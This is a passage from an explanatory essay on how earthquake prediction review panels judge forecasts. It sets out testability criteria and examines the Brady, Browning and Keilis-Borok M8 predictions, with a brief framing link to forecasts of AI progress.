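# What review panels require before accepting a forecast, and how AI forecasts measure up

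## What review panels decide and what they ask for

An earthquake review panel is an official group of experts that advises a public authority on whether a forecast is credible and whether anyone should act on it. The United States has two. The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC) advises the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency responsible for earthquake warnings, and the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (CEPEC) advises that state's emergency managers. Both have their origins in the 1970s, when a national panel of American scientists thought that routine, reliable earthquake prediction might be ten years away. Such prediction did not arrive in that time, but over the following decades seismologists worked out in some detail what a forecaster has to state before anyone can judge a forecast. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence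 also name an event, a date and sometimes a probability, so readers can hold them to most of the same requirements.

### Rewriting a vague claim

Seismologists accept the claim that "a big earthquake is coming to California," but nobody can check it. It has no date, so it can never be proved wrong, and "big" has no agreed meaning.

A prediction that gives a place and a date but no magnitude can still be easy to get right. LibreTexts' *Earthquake Forecasting by Scientists* gives the example of a person who predicts an earthquake in the Puget Sound region of Washington State during a given two-week period in June. A magnitude 2 earthquake follows. Earthquakes that small are common there, so a prediction that leaves out the magnitude will probably come true. Even a prediction that includes a magnitude can be too easy to get right if it covers a large area. The USGS gives the example of predicting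 a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States in the next 30 days, which some earthquake will always fit.

In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* (1996), the seismologist David Jackson wrote a version for California that leaves much less room for argument. His version predicts an earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more between 00:00 on 1 January 1996 and 00:00 on 1 January 1997, Greenwich time. Its hypocentre, the point underground where the rupture starts, will be less than 20 km deep, between latitudes 32.5 and 40 degrees north and longitudes 114 and 125 degrees west. The magnitude will come from the Harvard catalogue as it stands on 1 July 1997, and the location from a second named catalogue on the same day.

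The text needs this much detail because seismologists use several magnitude scales, different catalogues list different locations for the same event, and the keepers of catalogues revise them. Time zones matter too, since an earthquake at 11 p.m. on New Year's Eve in Los Angeles falls in the next year in Greenwich. Even this careful text contains an inconsistency. Jackson describes the area as including all of California, but the state extends north to 42 degrees, beyond the area his coordinates cover. A magnitude 6 earthquake near Eureka would fit his description but fall outside his coordinates. Anyone judging the forecast would have to go by the coordinates, which is why it helps to specify them.

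Anyone could now check the prediction, and it would still teach very little. Jackson puts the long-run rate of qualifying earthquakes in that area at about 1.5 a year. Suppose that they arrive at random and independently of one another at that average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of at least one in a period of *t* years, at a rate of *r* a year, is then

p₀ = 1 − exp(−*rt*)

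For *r* = 1.5 and *t* = 1, this formula gives 0.78, so someone with no theory would be right nearly four times in five. This 78% is the baseline, the probability from a simple forecast that any new forecast must beat. If a forecaster with a new method states 95%, the probability gain (the new probability divided by the baseline) is only about 1.2. For a one-month window, the same formula gives a baseline of about 12%. A forecaster who states 60% for that window claims a gain of about five, and a series of such forecasts could show fairly soon whether the claim holds.

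### Predictions and forecasts

From here on, "prediction" means a statement that a specified event will or will not happen in a given place and time. "Forecast" means a statement of the event's probability, and is also the general term for both. The USGS makes a similar distinction. It says a prediction must define an earthquake's date and time, location and magnitude, while a forecast gives probabilities, as in weather forecasting. It also says that no scientist, at the USGS or elsewhere, has ever predicted a major earthquake. Older writers are less strict, and many use "prediction" for statements that give a probability.

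One missed event is enough to make a prediction wrong, but a forecast of 30% is consistent with either outcome. A judge needs many such forecasts, or a rival forecast for the same event, to tell whether the number was a good one. Jackson favours forecasts even though predictions take the greater risk. He argues that a bare prediction is hard to test because it does not tell the judge how much weight a hit or a miss should carry. A user can also turn a probability into a yes or no by picking a threshold, but nobody can recover the probability from the yes or no. Jackson adds that probabilities keep the test of a scientific idea separate from the policy question of how to respond. A scientist who can only declare an alarm on or off has to decide, in choosing when to switch it on, how many false alarms the public should put up with.

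### The 1976 definition

Seismologists still quote the definition of an earthquake prediction from the US National Research Council's Panel on Earthquake Prediction. *What Constitutes an Earthquake Prediction?*, a chapter of the panel's 1976 report, requires a magnitude range, a geographical area and a time interval, each precise enough for others to judge readily whether the prediction succeeded or failed.

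The panel also demanded that scientists assign a confidence level to every prediction, since some would deserve far more trust than others, though it wanted low-confidence predictions considered too. Scientists also had to record and analyse failures as carefully as successes, because only the full record would show whether the whole effort was making progress.

According to the chapter, a statement that gives a place but no time is not a prediction, although such statements are valuable and zoning maps depend on them. An unexplained anomaly in the ground is not a prediction either. For such anomalies, the panel pointed to the Japanese practice of designating an "area of intensive study", which lets scientists watch a place closely without alarming residents. The panel accepted long time windows. "Within 25 years" can be a useful prediction for people who write building codes, although the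 public usually takes "prediction" to mean something much sooner.

In the National Academies' *Recommendations*, from the same report, the panel explained that somebody had to apply the definition because various groups were already issuing predictions and officials did not know how to evaluate them. The panel proposed a formal body to act as "the filter between those who issue predictions and those who are obliged to react". The body would not censor anyone or make predictions. The panel expected scrutiny by colleagues to make predictors more responsible, and it noted that California already had such a group.

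### The two councils

NEPEC was founded around the late 1970s, though accounts differ by a year or two. Updike (1989), in *Proceedings of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, gives 1979, under a federal law of 1977. The council's official USGS page, *National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC)*, gives 1980. Blanpied and Arrowsmith (2026), in *NEPEC*, count 48 years since its formation, which implies 1978.

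Updike records that from early on the council advised and the Director of the USGS decided whether and when to issue a prediction. The charter at the time barred USGS employees from chairing the council and required at least half the members to come from outside the agency. The current list has eleven members. Four work for the USGS, and most of the others work at universities or research institutes, including one in Britain and one in New Zealand.

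Thomas Jordan (2006) wrote in *Earthquake Predictability, Brick by Brick* that NEPEC had gone dormant ten years earlier, after repeated public failures made officials less enthusiastic about prediction research. A newly seated council met by telephone in March 2006. The latest meeting on the USGS list was in September 2021. NEPEC has since gone from an independent council to a subcommittee of the Scientific Earthquake Studies Advisory Committee, which advises the USGS earthquake programme more generally. According to Blanpied and Arrowsmith, its current work includes the use of machine learning and AI in earthquake forecasting, and a framework for advisories in Cascadia, the zone off the Pacific Northwest coast where one plate slides beneath another.

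CEPEC is currently the more active of the two. *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, from the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes a body of nine voting members and one non-voting member. The director of Cal OES can convene the council, and the State Geologist can ask for a meeting. The council reviews predictions for California, but it also meets when an earthquake or a volcanic event looks like a possible precursor of something larger, even if no one has made a prediction.

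Cal OES's *CEPEC Public Meeting Notice for July 16 2026* (2026) includes minutes of the council's March meeting. They show that the council's scientists recommend what an advisory statement should contain, but Cal OES writes it. At that meeting, Michael Blanpied reported that NEPEC had been re-established in a new form but had not yet met. The council set up a subcommittee to work with NEPEC on procedures for forecasts and predictions, including "emerging methodologies." The July agenda includes a formal request from NEPEC for help with the Cascadia framework.

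### What a method has to disclose

The 1976 definition covers a single prediction. Many forecasters offer a method instead, one that will go on producing alarms (declared periods and areas in which they expect an earthquake) for years. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, set out what the proponents of such a method owe their judges:

1. a quantitative description of the observations that trigger an alarm;
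2. a quantitative description of the earthquakes predicted, with ranges of time, place and magnitude;
3. documented evidence of every previous alarm;
4. a complete list of the earthquakes that the method predicted;
5. a complete list of the earthquakes that it missed.

The lists matter because a method can look good on any single measure. An alarm that is always on catches every earthquake, while one that comes on once in thirty years may never be false but still miss nearly every earthquake. A judge needs the hits, misses and false alarms together, along with the share of time and territory the alarms covered. Jackson held that VAN, a Greek method that looks for electrical signals in the ground, failed on the trigger and on the description of the target, and so was not ready to be evaluated.

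He did allow that a technique with no statistical record could earn some credit on physical grounds: a sensible relation between the locations of the signal and the earthquake, some evidence that the signal is connected to stress or strain, and a signal that appears during earthquakes as well as before them. Passing these tests would make the technique plausible but would not show that it works.

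In *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction*, Jackson's main demand was that nobody adjust parameters or make arbitrary decisions once a test has begun. A method may still revise its probabilities after each new earthquake, provided that its makers fixed the rule for doing so beforehand. They should also state what ends the test, for instance whether a prediction lapses once a qualifying earthquake has occurred or renews itself for the next one. Jackson wrote that an earthquake just outside a predicted region creates a strong temptation to bend the boundary or adjust the data.

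Jordan met the same difficulty as an organiser of tests. Active researchers keep adjusting parameters or replacing algorithms to improve their procedures, so their predictions change too. This is ordinary good practice for researchers, but it leaves outsiders with nothing fixed to evaluate. Jordan added that journal articles usually gave too little detail for anyone else to reconstruct the test.

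The baseline causes as much trouble as the method. Some stretches of a plate boundary are far more active than others, and one earthquake tends to be followed by more. A forecaster who declares alarms at random times in active places will therefore easily beat a baseline that spreads the risk evenly over the map, without having discovered anything. A fair baseline has to include known patterns like these. Jackson admitted that this was difficult because reliable catalogues were short and large earthquakes were rare, and in 1996 he knew of no comprehensive baseline ready for use.

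In principle, a failed prediction counts against the theory behind it, but Jackson observed that few scientists would completely reject a theory for one failure. I think this is the best argument for a complete record of predictions, because a proponent can explain away one miss far more easily than ten.

In 2015 the USGS announced that NEPEC would finalise a public statement on the proper way to pose and test earthquake predictions and forecasts. The council approved the text at a telephone meeting on 1 September 2016 (announced in USGS, 2016), and the USGS published it as *Recommendations from NEPEC on evaluating earthquake predictions* (2016).

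### A checklist of seven items

The requirements can be reduced to seven, although no panel has issued the list in this form. The event, place, dates and probability come from the 1976 definition, the baseline and fixed parameters come from Jackson, and the complete record appears in both. The right-hand column of the table applies the list to Jackson's prediction for California.

| Item | What the forecaster states in advance | Jackson's California example |
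|---|---|---|
| Target event | The kind of event and the threshold it must reach to count | An earthquake of moment magnitude 6.0 or more |
| Place | Boundaries that put any event clearly inside or outside | A box of latitude and longitude, to a depth of 20 km |
| Start and end dates | Both ends of the window, with the time zone | The calendar year 1996, Greenwich time |
| Probability | A number, or at least a range | None |
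| Baseline | The probability of the same event under a simple forecast | 78%, from a rate of 1.5 a year |
| Method | Steps that others can reproduce, with fixed parameters | None |
| Resolution and record | The rule and data source that decide the outcome, and a complete list of the forecaster's forecasts | Two named catalogues as of 1 July 1997; no list |

Jackson wrote the example to show how to word a prediction, so he isn't at fault for the gaps. Careful wording like his would settle any dispute about whether the earthquake had happened, but it would not tell a reader why anyone expected it.

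Some items are harder to supply than others, and some are more damaging to omit. A forecast needs both a target event and a window to be tested, and without a probability the test is weak. Members of NEPEC have pressed forecasters to give one. At a 1988 meeting, according to Updike's minutes, Keiiti Aki told a visiting scientist that his prediction needed a probability to be meaningful, and that even a range of probabilities would help.

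### What it means to accept a forecast

A panel can accept a forecast in three senses, and a good deal of public confusion comes from running them together.

In the least demanding sense, accepting a forecast means judging it fit to be tested. Jordan calls such a forecast a scientific prediction, meaning a testable hypothesis about where and when an earthquake will happen and how large it will be. It may be quite wrong, and it may concern tiny earthquakes, or earthquakes on a remote fault, that no emergency manager cares about. Accepting it in this sense commits a panel only to the view that the outcome will be informative. Jordan worried that when such an experiment concerns large earthquakes near cities, people easily mistake it for an official warning.

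A panel that calls a forecast scientifically credible has also examined the method and evidence, and thinks the stated probability is reasonable, or at least better than the baseline. The 1976 panel had this judgement in mind when it wanted a body to advise agencies on the validity of predictions. Credibility comes in degrees, and a testable forecast isn't necessarily credible, since even a prediction taken from a horoscope can have an exact date, place and magnitude.

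The size of a forecast's probability is a poor guide to whether the forecast is fit to act on. Jordan defines a useful prediction as advance warning accurate enough in space and time to justify preparing a community. How accurate it must be depends on the action. A credible forecast of a great earthquake within 25 years justifies strengthening buildings but not evacuating them. A chance of a few per cent over the next few days may justify putting emergency crews on alert, because an alert costs little and the loss could be enormous.

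California had two response plans from 1990, one for predictions that the California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (CEPEC) had validated and one for possible foreshocks. Goltz (2026) described them to the council in March, in *California Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council Meeting Presentation History of Advisory Plan*. The plan for validated predictions graded the response by probability, as slight (10% or less), moderate (11 to 49%) or high (50% and above). It also set three levels of readiness, based on both probability and likely consequences. The foreshock plan drew on a finding that about 5% of moderate Californian earthquakes are followed by a larger one within five days and 10 km. As a rule of thumb, when an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more occurs on a fault with a history of large ones, the council makes a rapid assessment and sends a statement to the state's emergency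 services office (Cal OES).

On the prediction plan's scale, a 5% chance is slight. Yet California has activated the foreshock plan many times since 1990 and has never activated the prediction plan. Goltz calls the foreshock plan outdated, and he told the council that the danger after a possible foreshock often fades before its members can convene.

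## Dated predictions rejected for want of a method: Peru 1981 and New Madrid 1990

In 1981 NEPEC rejected a government geophysicist's prediction of an enormous earthquake off Peru. In 1990 a NEPEC working group rejected a business consultant's prediction of an earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri. Both predictions gave a date, a place and a magnitude, which met the first few items on the seven-item checklist, but neither man could show how he had derived the date from his theory.

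### From rock bursts to Lima

Brian Brady worked for the US Bureau of Mines, where he studied rock bursts, which are sudden and often violent fractures in the rock around deep mine shafts. *A Seismological Retrospective of the Brady-Spence Prediction* (Hough, 2010) describes how he extended this work to earthquakes. Brady held that rock under stress forms cracks and then a wider zone of weakness around them, and that tiny fractures become more frequent, then less frequent, before the whole zone gives way. He also argued that the warning period before a failure in a mine depended on the size of the failure in the same way that other researchers had reported for earthquakes, and concluded that both involved similar processes.

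Hough finds good evidence that small and large earthquakes follow the same rules. But this evidence applies to rock bursts only if the same process causes both rock bursts and earthquakes, which Brady assumed.

Brady then looked back at the 1971 earthquake at Sylmar, near Los Angeles, and thought he saw the same rise and fall in small earthquakes before it. In October 1974 a magnitude 8.1 earthquake southwest of Lima killed 78 people. Its aftershocks died down abruptly after a large one on 9 November, and Brady took the quiet as a sign that preparation for a far larger earthquake had begun. William Spence, a geophysicist at the USGS, judged that the offshore fault zone could produce one. The prediction became known by both men's names, although Brady set the dates.

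Brady kept changing those dates. The versions below come from Hough and from *An earthquake warning has been discounted*, a March 1981 report in The Christian Science Monitor.

| When Brady stated it | What he predicted |
|---|---|
| August 1977 | Magnitude 8.4 near Lima in late 1980 |
| June 1978 | Magnitude 9.2 ± 0.2 in late October to November 1981 |
| May 1980 | A major earthquake in August 1981 and another in May 1982 |
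| By March 1981 | Major earthquakes on 10 August and 15 September 1981 |
| April 1981 | A foreshock of magnitude 8.2–8.4 on 28 June 1981, then a mainshock above 9 |
| By 25 June 1981 | A new date of 10 July 1981 |

The change in magnitude from 8.4 to 9.2 alone meant an earthquake releasing about sixteen times as much energy. Each version of the prediction looked precise, but the revisions made it very hard to count any of them as a failure. The date in late 1980, for example, could never count as a miss, because Brady had replaced it more than two years before it arrived. He had also expected foreshocks above magnitude 4.5 near Lima in the autumn of 1980. Only minor tremors came, and according to the *Monitor*, Brady took these to mean that activity was picking up.

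Later writers sometimes confuse the versions of Brady's prediction. LibreTexts' *Memories of the Future* gives 28 June as the preferred date for the great earthquake, while Hough says Brady expected only the foreshock that day.

### What the prediction did in Peru

Peruvians began to hear of the prediction in late 1979. The following February, the president of the Peruvian Red Cross asked the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance for help, and the Peruvian press obtained the list of supplies, which included 100,000 body bags. Foreign tourism fell, and requests for information overwhelmed the civil defence. When John Filson of the USGS visited Lima in June 1981, every newspaper had at least one front-page story about Brady. Property values had fallen drastically, and staff at his hotel told him bookings were about a third of normal.

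Scientists at the USGS had doubted the prediction for some time. At a meeting in May 1979, several of them pointed out that Brady had not published a full account of his theory or a demonstration that it worked. Paul Krumpe, the science adviser at the disaster assistance office, left the same meeting impressed. He told his director that the equations were exceptionally complex and that several USGS participants had admitted they couldn't follow the theory.

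Nobody was eager to attack the prediction in public. Robert Wesson, a USGS official, wrote in 1980 that doing so would mean telling people that no large earthquake would strike Peru in the next few years, which no one would want to say. The Peruvian government eventually asked the United States for an official evaluation.

### The hearing in January 1981

Lynn Sykes, a member of NEPEC, recalled in the AIP interview *Lynn Sykes* that the council first met to consider this single case. Nine members gathered in Golden, Colorado, on 26 and 27 January 1981, with television crews present. Brady had counted on two days to explain his prediction, but Clarence Allen, the chair, suggested that Brady and Spence finish in five hours, including hour-long blocks without interruption.

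Midway through the first day, Brady turned to his newest ideas, which involved magnetic forces, thermodynamic stability and equations he likened to Einstein's field equation. When he reached "cosmological horizons", Allen stopped him, saying "no one is understanding what is going on." Several members objected that they had received nothing about these theories beforehand. Allen reminded Brady that everyone had known about the meeting for months.

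On the second day the questions became more pointed. One member asked Brady to write down the equations for his horizons in the simplest case. When Brady hedged, Wesson asked how the panel could be sure the prediction didn't come from *The Tibetan Book of the Dead*. James Rice, a nonvoting consultant, asked Brady to relate his ideas to existing research on fracture, which had solved many of the basic problems.

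After repeated requests, Brady produced one simple equation, which made the duration of the precursory pattern proportional to the size of the coming earthquake. The panel saw at once that it didn't fit his Peru prediction. Brady had traced the pattern over roughly eight years before the Sylmar earthquake in California, which was about magnitude 6.6. In Peru the pattern had begun only seven years earlier, yet he expected it to end in an earthquake above magnitude 9. By his equation, the Peruvian pattern should have lasted longer than the Californian one, however he measured size. Brady replied that temperature and "precursor loading" also played a part, and Wesson said he supposed that was why they needed the equation.

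Other influences might well alter the timing, but if they could make the warning period shorter for a great earthquake than for a moderate one, they affected the date more than the one relation Brady had written down. Without a formula for them, nobody else could calculate August 1981 from the Peruvian data, or tell whether the same data implied 1985.

Barry Raleigh, another member, told Brady that his earthquake patterns were "clearly ad hoc" and that he could see no connection between them and the theory. He also said Brady's published work contained errors. Keiiti Aki had already identified one in a paper circulating in draft.

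The council acknowledged that it could not rule out a major earthquake on any given day, but said it had seen "nothing in the observed… data, or in the theory insofar as presented" to support the times, locations and magnitudes that Brady had predicted.

### Whether the panel was hostile to a new idea

*The Politics of Earthquake Prediction* (Olson, Podesta and Nigg, 1989) gave a different reading. Two of its three authors are social scientists, including the lead author, a political scientist. Hough summarises its conclusion as being that the scientific community's response was an example of the hostility that, according to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, often greets research that challenges accepted ideas. LibreTexts records harsher descriptions from the time, of the hearing as a "trial and execution" and of the panel as partisans ready to destroy a dedicated scientist's career.

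Some of the evidence supports them. Spence later said that the panel had cut Brady off at every turn. Hough reports that by the end of the first day every member had concluded that the theories were no basis for a prediction, and Sykes flew home before the second. Wesson's remark about *The Tibetan Book of the Dead* wasn't a neutral request for information. Hough works for the USGS and drew on the recollections of five scientists who had opposed or evaluated the prediction, although she also heard from Brady.

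But her account of the transcript weakens the charge that the panel rejected the idea because it was new. The members asked for equations, papers they could read beforehand, and the steps that led from the observations to the dates. They would have needed these to evaluate an orthodox theory too.

Other scientists had not excluded Brady. *Nature* had published one of his papers in 1974, and a specialist journal published several more. Hough thinks the statistics in his *Nature* paper were no weaker than those in many other prediction papers of the period. She also links the sharper tone of the second day to news stories that portrayed the panel as unable to understand a brilliant maverick.

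She leaves open whether some of Brady's ideas were worth pursuing. He drew partly on critical point theory, which deals with systems close to a sudden change of state, and other seismologists have since applied it to earthquake patterns. His own short paper on the subject didn't appear until 1994, so the council had nothing like it to read in 1981. The council's phrase "insofar as presented" was fair, because it had found that Brady hadn't presented enough of his theory for anyone to use, but had not shown that the theory was false.

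In *The perils of predicting earthquakes*, a September 1981 report in The Christian Science Monitor, Raleigh argued that forecasters could be sued if a warning proved wrong, or if they kept quiet and an earthquake struck. He feared that this would make scientists reluctant to share what they knew, and wanted the law to protect them.

### How the dates ran out

The council's verdict did little to calm people in Peru. Filson was in Lima on 28 June to repeat that the prediction had no scientific standing. The day passed without an earthquake, and a newspaper there ran the front-page headline "NO PASO NADA" (nothing happened). Spence had disavowed the prediction earlier that month. To his credit, Brady had said in advance that he would withdraw the prediction if the first predicted shock failed to occur. He did so on 20 July, after the replacement date of 10 July had also passed.

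Filson had counted at least three changes of date since May. He wrote that if Brady could go on in this way, "he will eventually get a hit". The arithmetic supports him. If each of *n* separate windows has a probability *p* of containing a suitable earthquake by chance, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a forecaster names ten time windows, each with a 5% chance of a hit, the chance of at least one hit is about 40%. A reader who sees only the successful prediction will think the forecaster succeeded at something that had a 1-in-20 chance.

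In June 1979 Brady wrote that preparation had begun for an earthquake of about magnitude 7 in the Salton Sea region of California. That October a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near the Mexican border, about 50 km south of the Salton Sea. Spence called this an "apparently successful forecast" and told Wesson that it lent credibility to the Peruvian prediction. But the earthquake was smaller than Brady had specified and in a neighbouring area, and he had not said beforehand how close a match would count as a success.

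### Browning's date for New Madrid

Iben Browning was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who sold a newsletter on climate and its effects. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) covers his prediction and reprints the report of the eleven-member NEPEC working group. Its lead author is the same William Spence who had supported Brady.

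Browning never wrote out his prediction in full, so the group pieced it together from newsletters, talks, a videotape and a telephone call in September 1990. In the final version, he gave a 50% probability of an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 in the New Madrid region on 2–3 December 1990, plus or minus two days. The group took this to mean 1 to 5 December, although the range he gave starts on 30 November.

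Browning did better than Brady by giving a probability and keeping to his date, but his place and magnitude changed. In a table from 1985 he listed 3 December 1990 among 35 days of "geological danger" and named no place. He spoke of the Memphis area in 1988 and of New Madrid by name in late 1989. For most of 1990 he gave the magnitude as 7 or more, and he did not settle on 6.5 to 7.5 until September.

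The working group asked for much the same elements as the 1976 panel, plus a scientific rationale. It agreed that the prediction, once assembled, was specific enough to evaluate. For a short-term prediction to affect public policy, the group also required credible evidence that the probability of an earthquake in the predicted window was well above the accepted long-term level.

Browning's 50% was far above that level. Spence and colleagues put the chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake at New Madrid in any given two days at about 1 in 60,000, which implies a probability gain of 30,000. This comparison overstates the gain, because Browning's window was longer and his magnitude range started lower. A more generous baseline would count every earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. The working group cited an estimate of a 40 to 63% chance of at least one in 15 years. If these earthquakes follow a Poisson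 process, the chance in any five days is between 0.05 and 0.09%, so Browning was still claiming a gain of more than 500.

He based his case for such a gain on tides. The Moon and Sun slightly deform the solid Earth as well as the oceans, and their pull is strongest when they line up with the Earth while the Moon is close. In early December 1990 a full Moon, the Moon's closest approach and its most northerly position would nearly coincide. Browning thought the extra load could set off a fault already near failure. He also believed that tides follow a 179-year cycle, so the tides of 1990 would repeat those he thought had triggered three great earthquakes near New Madrid in the winter of 1811–12.

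The working group recalculated the tides with the program Browning had used. At his chosen latitude, the pull on 30 December 1982 was 0.06% weaker than the pull expected in December 1990, and the pull on 19 December 1964 was 0.07% stronger. Elsewhere, the volume gives differences ten times as large, which would still be tiny. Neither date brought a significant earthquake. At New Madrid, the stress would exceed that of a peak in January 1988 by about 0.3 millibars, less than ordinary changes in air pressure often produce. The 179-year cycle also failed, because the tidal peak corresponding to December 1990 came at the end of 1813, well after the earthquakes it was supposed to explain.

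In 1990 the evidence on whether tides trigger earthquakes was mixed. A study by Hartzell and Heaton had found a weak correlation in a worldwide catalogue, but it could be explained if tides triggered just one earthquake in 80. An effect that small could not be used to predict an earthquake on a particular fault at a particular full Moon. Browning said he chose the fault by searching the scientific literature for places where enough strain had built up. The group knew of no way to determine how close a fault was to failure, and saw no reason to prefer New Madrid to the Aleutians or Japan.

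### Testing his record against chance

Browning and his supporters relied heavily on his past successes. The working group therefore took his list of danger days and asked how many large earthquakes would have fallen near them by luck. If *N* earthquakes occur at random over *D* days, and the windows cover *d* of those days, the expected number of hits is

*N* × *d* / *D*

Between January 1986 and late September 1990, 164 earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more occurred worldwide. Browning had listed 16 danger days in that period, and the group allowed him three days on either side of each, which made 112 days out of 1,732. Chance alone would give 164 × 112 / 1,732, or 10.6 hits, and he had 12. A count that averages 10.6 will often vary by about three in either direction, so his result is consistent with chance.

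With the last months of 1985 included, Browning had 14 hits against an expected 13.7. When the group counted only earthquakes between 30 and 60 degrees from the equator, the latitudes he had stressed, he had three hits against an expected 4.2. The group had to choose the magnitude threshold and the length of the windows because he had never fixed either. It admitted that it could only approximate his method, and that a rigorous test was impossible without a set of written predictions.

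The best-known success credited to Browning was predicting the earthquake that struck the San Francisco area on 17 October 1989. Indiana University Media School's *How the media covered the "earthquake"* traces the coverage in Memphis to a newspaper item that introduced him as "a scientist who correctly predicted October's San Francisco earthquake". A transcript of a talk he gave a week before the earthquake shows that he predicted several earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more "around the world", and perhaps a volcano or two, but did not mention California. About 110 earthquakes of that size occur each year, so by the Poisson formula, any three-day period has about a 60% chance of including at least one.

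### A verdict six weeks before the date

On 18 May 1990, a consortium of state emergency officials asked NEPEC to evaluate the prediction. The council declined because it considered the prediction scientifically insignificant, as it had most of the roughly 300 predictions it had received since 1977. The USGS did not ask for a full evaluation until 20 September. The working group then wrote its report in less than two weeks, and the USGS released it on 18 October.

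By then the prediction had the support of David Stewart, a geophysicist who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university. He told reporters that chance alone could not explain Browning's results. On 26 September a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck near Cape Girardeau, Missouri. It made the prediction seem more credible, although nearly 20 earthquakes of about that size had struck the region since 1900. The day after the report came out, Stewart said that scientists had neither verified nor disproved Browning's method.

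Schools kept announcing closures after the report. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million to add earthquake cover to their insurance, and up to 40,000 of the state's pupils missed school on 3 December. More than 30 television and radio trucks came to New Madrid, but no earthquake occurred.

LibreTexts suggests that NEPEC inadvertently built up the story by rejecting the prediction. Spence and colleagues conclude instead that scientists should have rebutted the prediction firmly as soon as coverage began to grow. The dates support their view, because alarm was already widespread in September, while the council was still silent. Spence and colleagues also had the impression that people were calmer around Memphis, where the university had kept explaining what was wrong with the prediction. They call this impression subjective, and one of them worked at that university.

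### What a hit would have proved

A miss on 3 December was weak evidence against Browning's 50% forecast, though many people had waited for that date to judge it. The chance of a miss was 50% if his figure was right and nearly 100% if the baseline was right, so a miss favoured the baseline by only about two to one. Browning had also given probabilities near 50% for Tokyo and for a fault near San Francisco. If the three forecasts are treated as independent, their misses together favoured the baseline by about eight to one. According to Stewart, Browning was also virtually certain that a major earthquake would strike somewhere between 30 and 60 degrees north on or about 3 December. That claim failed, as no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more occurred anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

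Even if Browning's New Madrid prediction had come true, a panel would still have had to ask him to commit to fixed rules and then test them on future earthquakes. A hit would have looked like overwhelming evidence in his favour, since his figure of 50% was more than 500 times the baseline, but NEPEC had received some 300 predictions. If each had a 1% chance of coming true by luck, about three would have done so, and the public would have heard much more about those three than about the rest. Nobody could have repeated Browning's method either, because he described his figure as "an estimate from observation" and had no written rule for choosing one fault over another.

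## A computed alarm with unclear limits: the Keilis-Borok predictions for California, 1988 and 2004

Unlike Browning, Vladimir Keilis-Borok had a written rule. He was a geophysicist at the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow, where his group had developed computer programs that search earthquake catalogues for the patterns seen before past large earthquakes. In 1986 the group used one of these programs, M8, to declare an alarm for an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more in California and western Nevada. Lynn Sykes, who by then chaired NEPEC, understood that Mikhail Gorbachev had passed the prediction to Ronald Reagan at their summit in Reykjavik. NEPEC examined the prediction on 6 and 7 June 1988. The proceedings edited by Updike reprint the letters, reviews and calculations along with the minutes.

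### How M8 produces an alarm

M8 needs only a list of earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. The group believed that smaller earthquakes over a wide area behave unusually in the years before a very large one. The group had no adequate theory to explain this, so it looked for the pattern in past records.

The user first chooses M₀, the smallest magnitude that counts as a target event. This sets the size of the area to be searched, a circle whose diameter in degrees is

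exp(M₀ − 5.6) + 1

For magnitude 8 the circle is 12 degrees across, or about 1,300 km. For magnitude 7.5 it is about 850 km across. The program then works through these steps:

1. Separate aftershocks from main shocks.
2. Find two lower magnitude limits, one that the area's main shocks exceed 10 times a year on average and one that they exceed 20 times a year. These limits let the same program run in busy and quiet regions.
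3. Every six months, calculate seven numbers. Two count the main shocks of the past six years, and two measure how far that count departs from the long-term trend. Two more compare the average size of the ruptures with the distance between them. The last is the largest number of aftershocks that followed any one medium-sized main shock within 30 days, over the past year.
4. Mark a number as abnormally large if it is in the top 10% of its range of values, or the top 25% for the aftershock count.
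5. Declare an alarm if at least six of the seven numbers have been abnormally large within the past three years, with all four kinds of measure represented, at two half-yearly checks in a row.

The group called such an alarm, which lasts five years, a "time of increased probability". An alarm requires a recent burst of aftershocks, because the aftershock count is the only measure of its kind.

The group fitted M8's settings to the years before six of the nine earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in the worldwide catalogue for 1965 to 1982. Bernard Minster, a geophysicist who reviewed the method for NEPEC, understood that the group had dropped the other three because the records of small earthquakes there were incomplete. Leon Knopoff of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had discussed the work in Moscow, wrote that no significant build-up of smaller earthquakes had preceded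 those three. Both could be true, since a poor catalogue would not show a build-up. But if a group drops large earthquakes because they lack the pattern, it will find the pattern before the ones that remain.

The group then applied M8 to nine regions. In three of them it produced no alarms, and no large earthquakes occurred. In the other six regions, eight of the nine large earthquakes fell within alarms, as did two of the three that struck after the catalogues ended. The alarms took up 16% of the space and time examined, and two were false. Knopoff knew of no other empirical method with such a record on large earthquakes, and he urged the council to take any M8 prediction very seriously.

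Richard Haubrich, the other outside reviewer, calculated that with 16% of space and time under alarm, random guesses would catch at least eight of nine earthquakes about three times in a million. But the group had used some of the nine to develop the method, so Haubrich took out the western United States, a Romanian earthquake for which the group had adjusted the settings, and two earthquakes that he believed it had used in the fitting. The probability rose to at least 0.6%, about 2,000 times higher. That is still small, but he thought M8 had so many adjustable settings that moving the magnitude limits by a few tenths could wipe out its successes. He regretted that nobody could test seismologists blind with placebos, as biologists do in their experiments.

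### The area and the end date

The magnitude of the target event stayed the same throughout, but the other limits of the prediction depended on which document a reader had.

| Version | Area | End of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, September 1986 | A rectangle of 7 degrees of latitude by 9 of longitude | End of 1987 |
| Keilis-Borok's letter, autumn 1987 | All of California and adjacent Nevada | End of 1988 |
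| A printout among his handouts, June 1988 | A circle about 850 km across | 1 July 1992 |
| Statement agreed with Updike, 6 June 1988 | A circle 900 km across, extended by 100 km to the north and south | End of 1991 |

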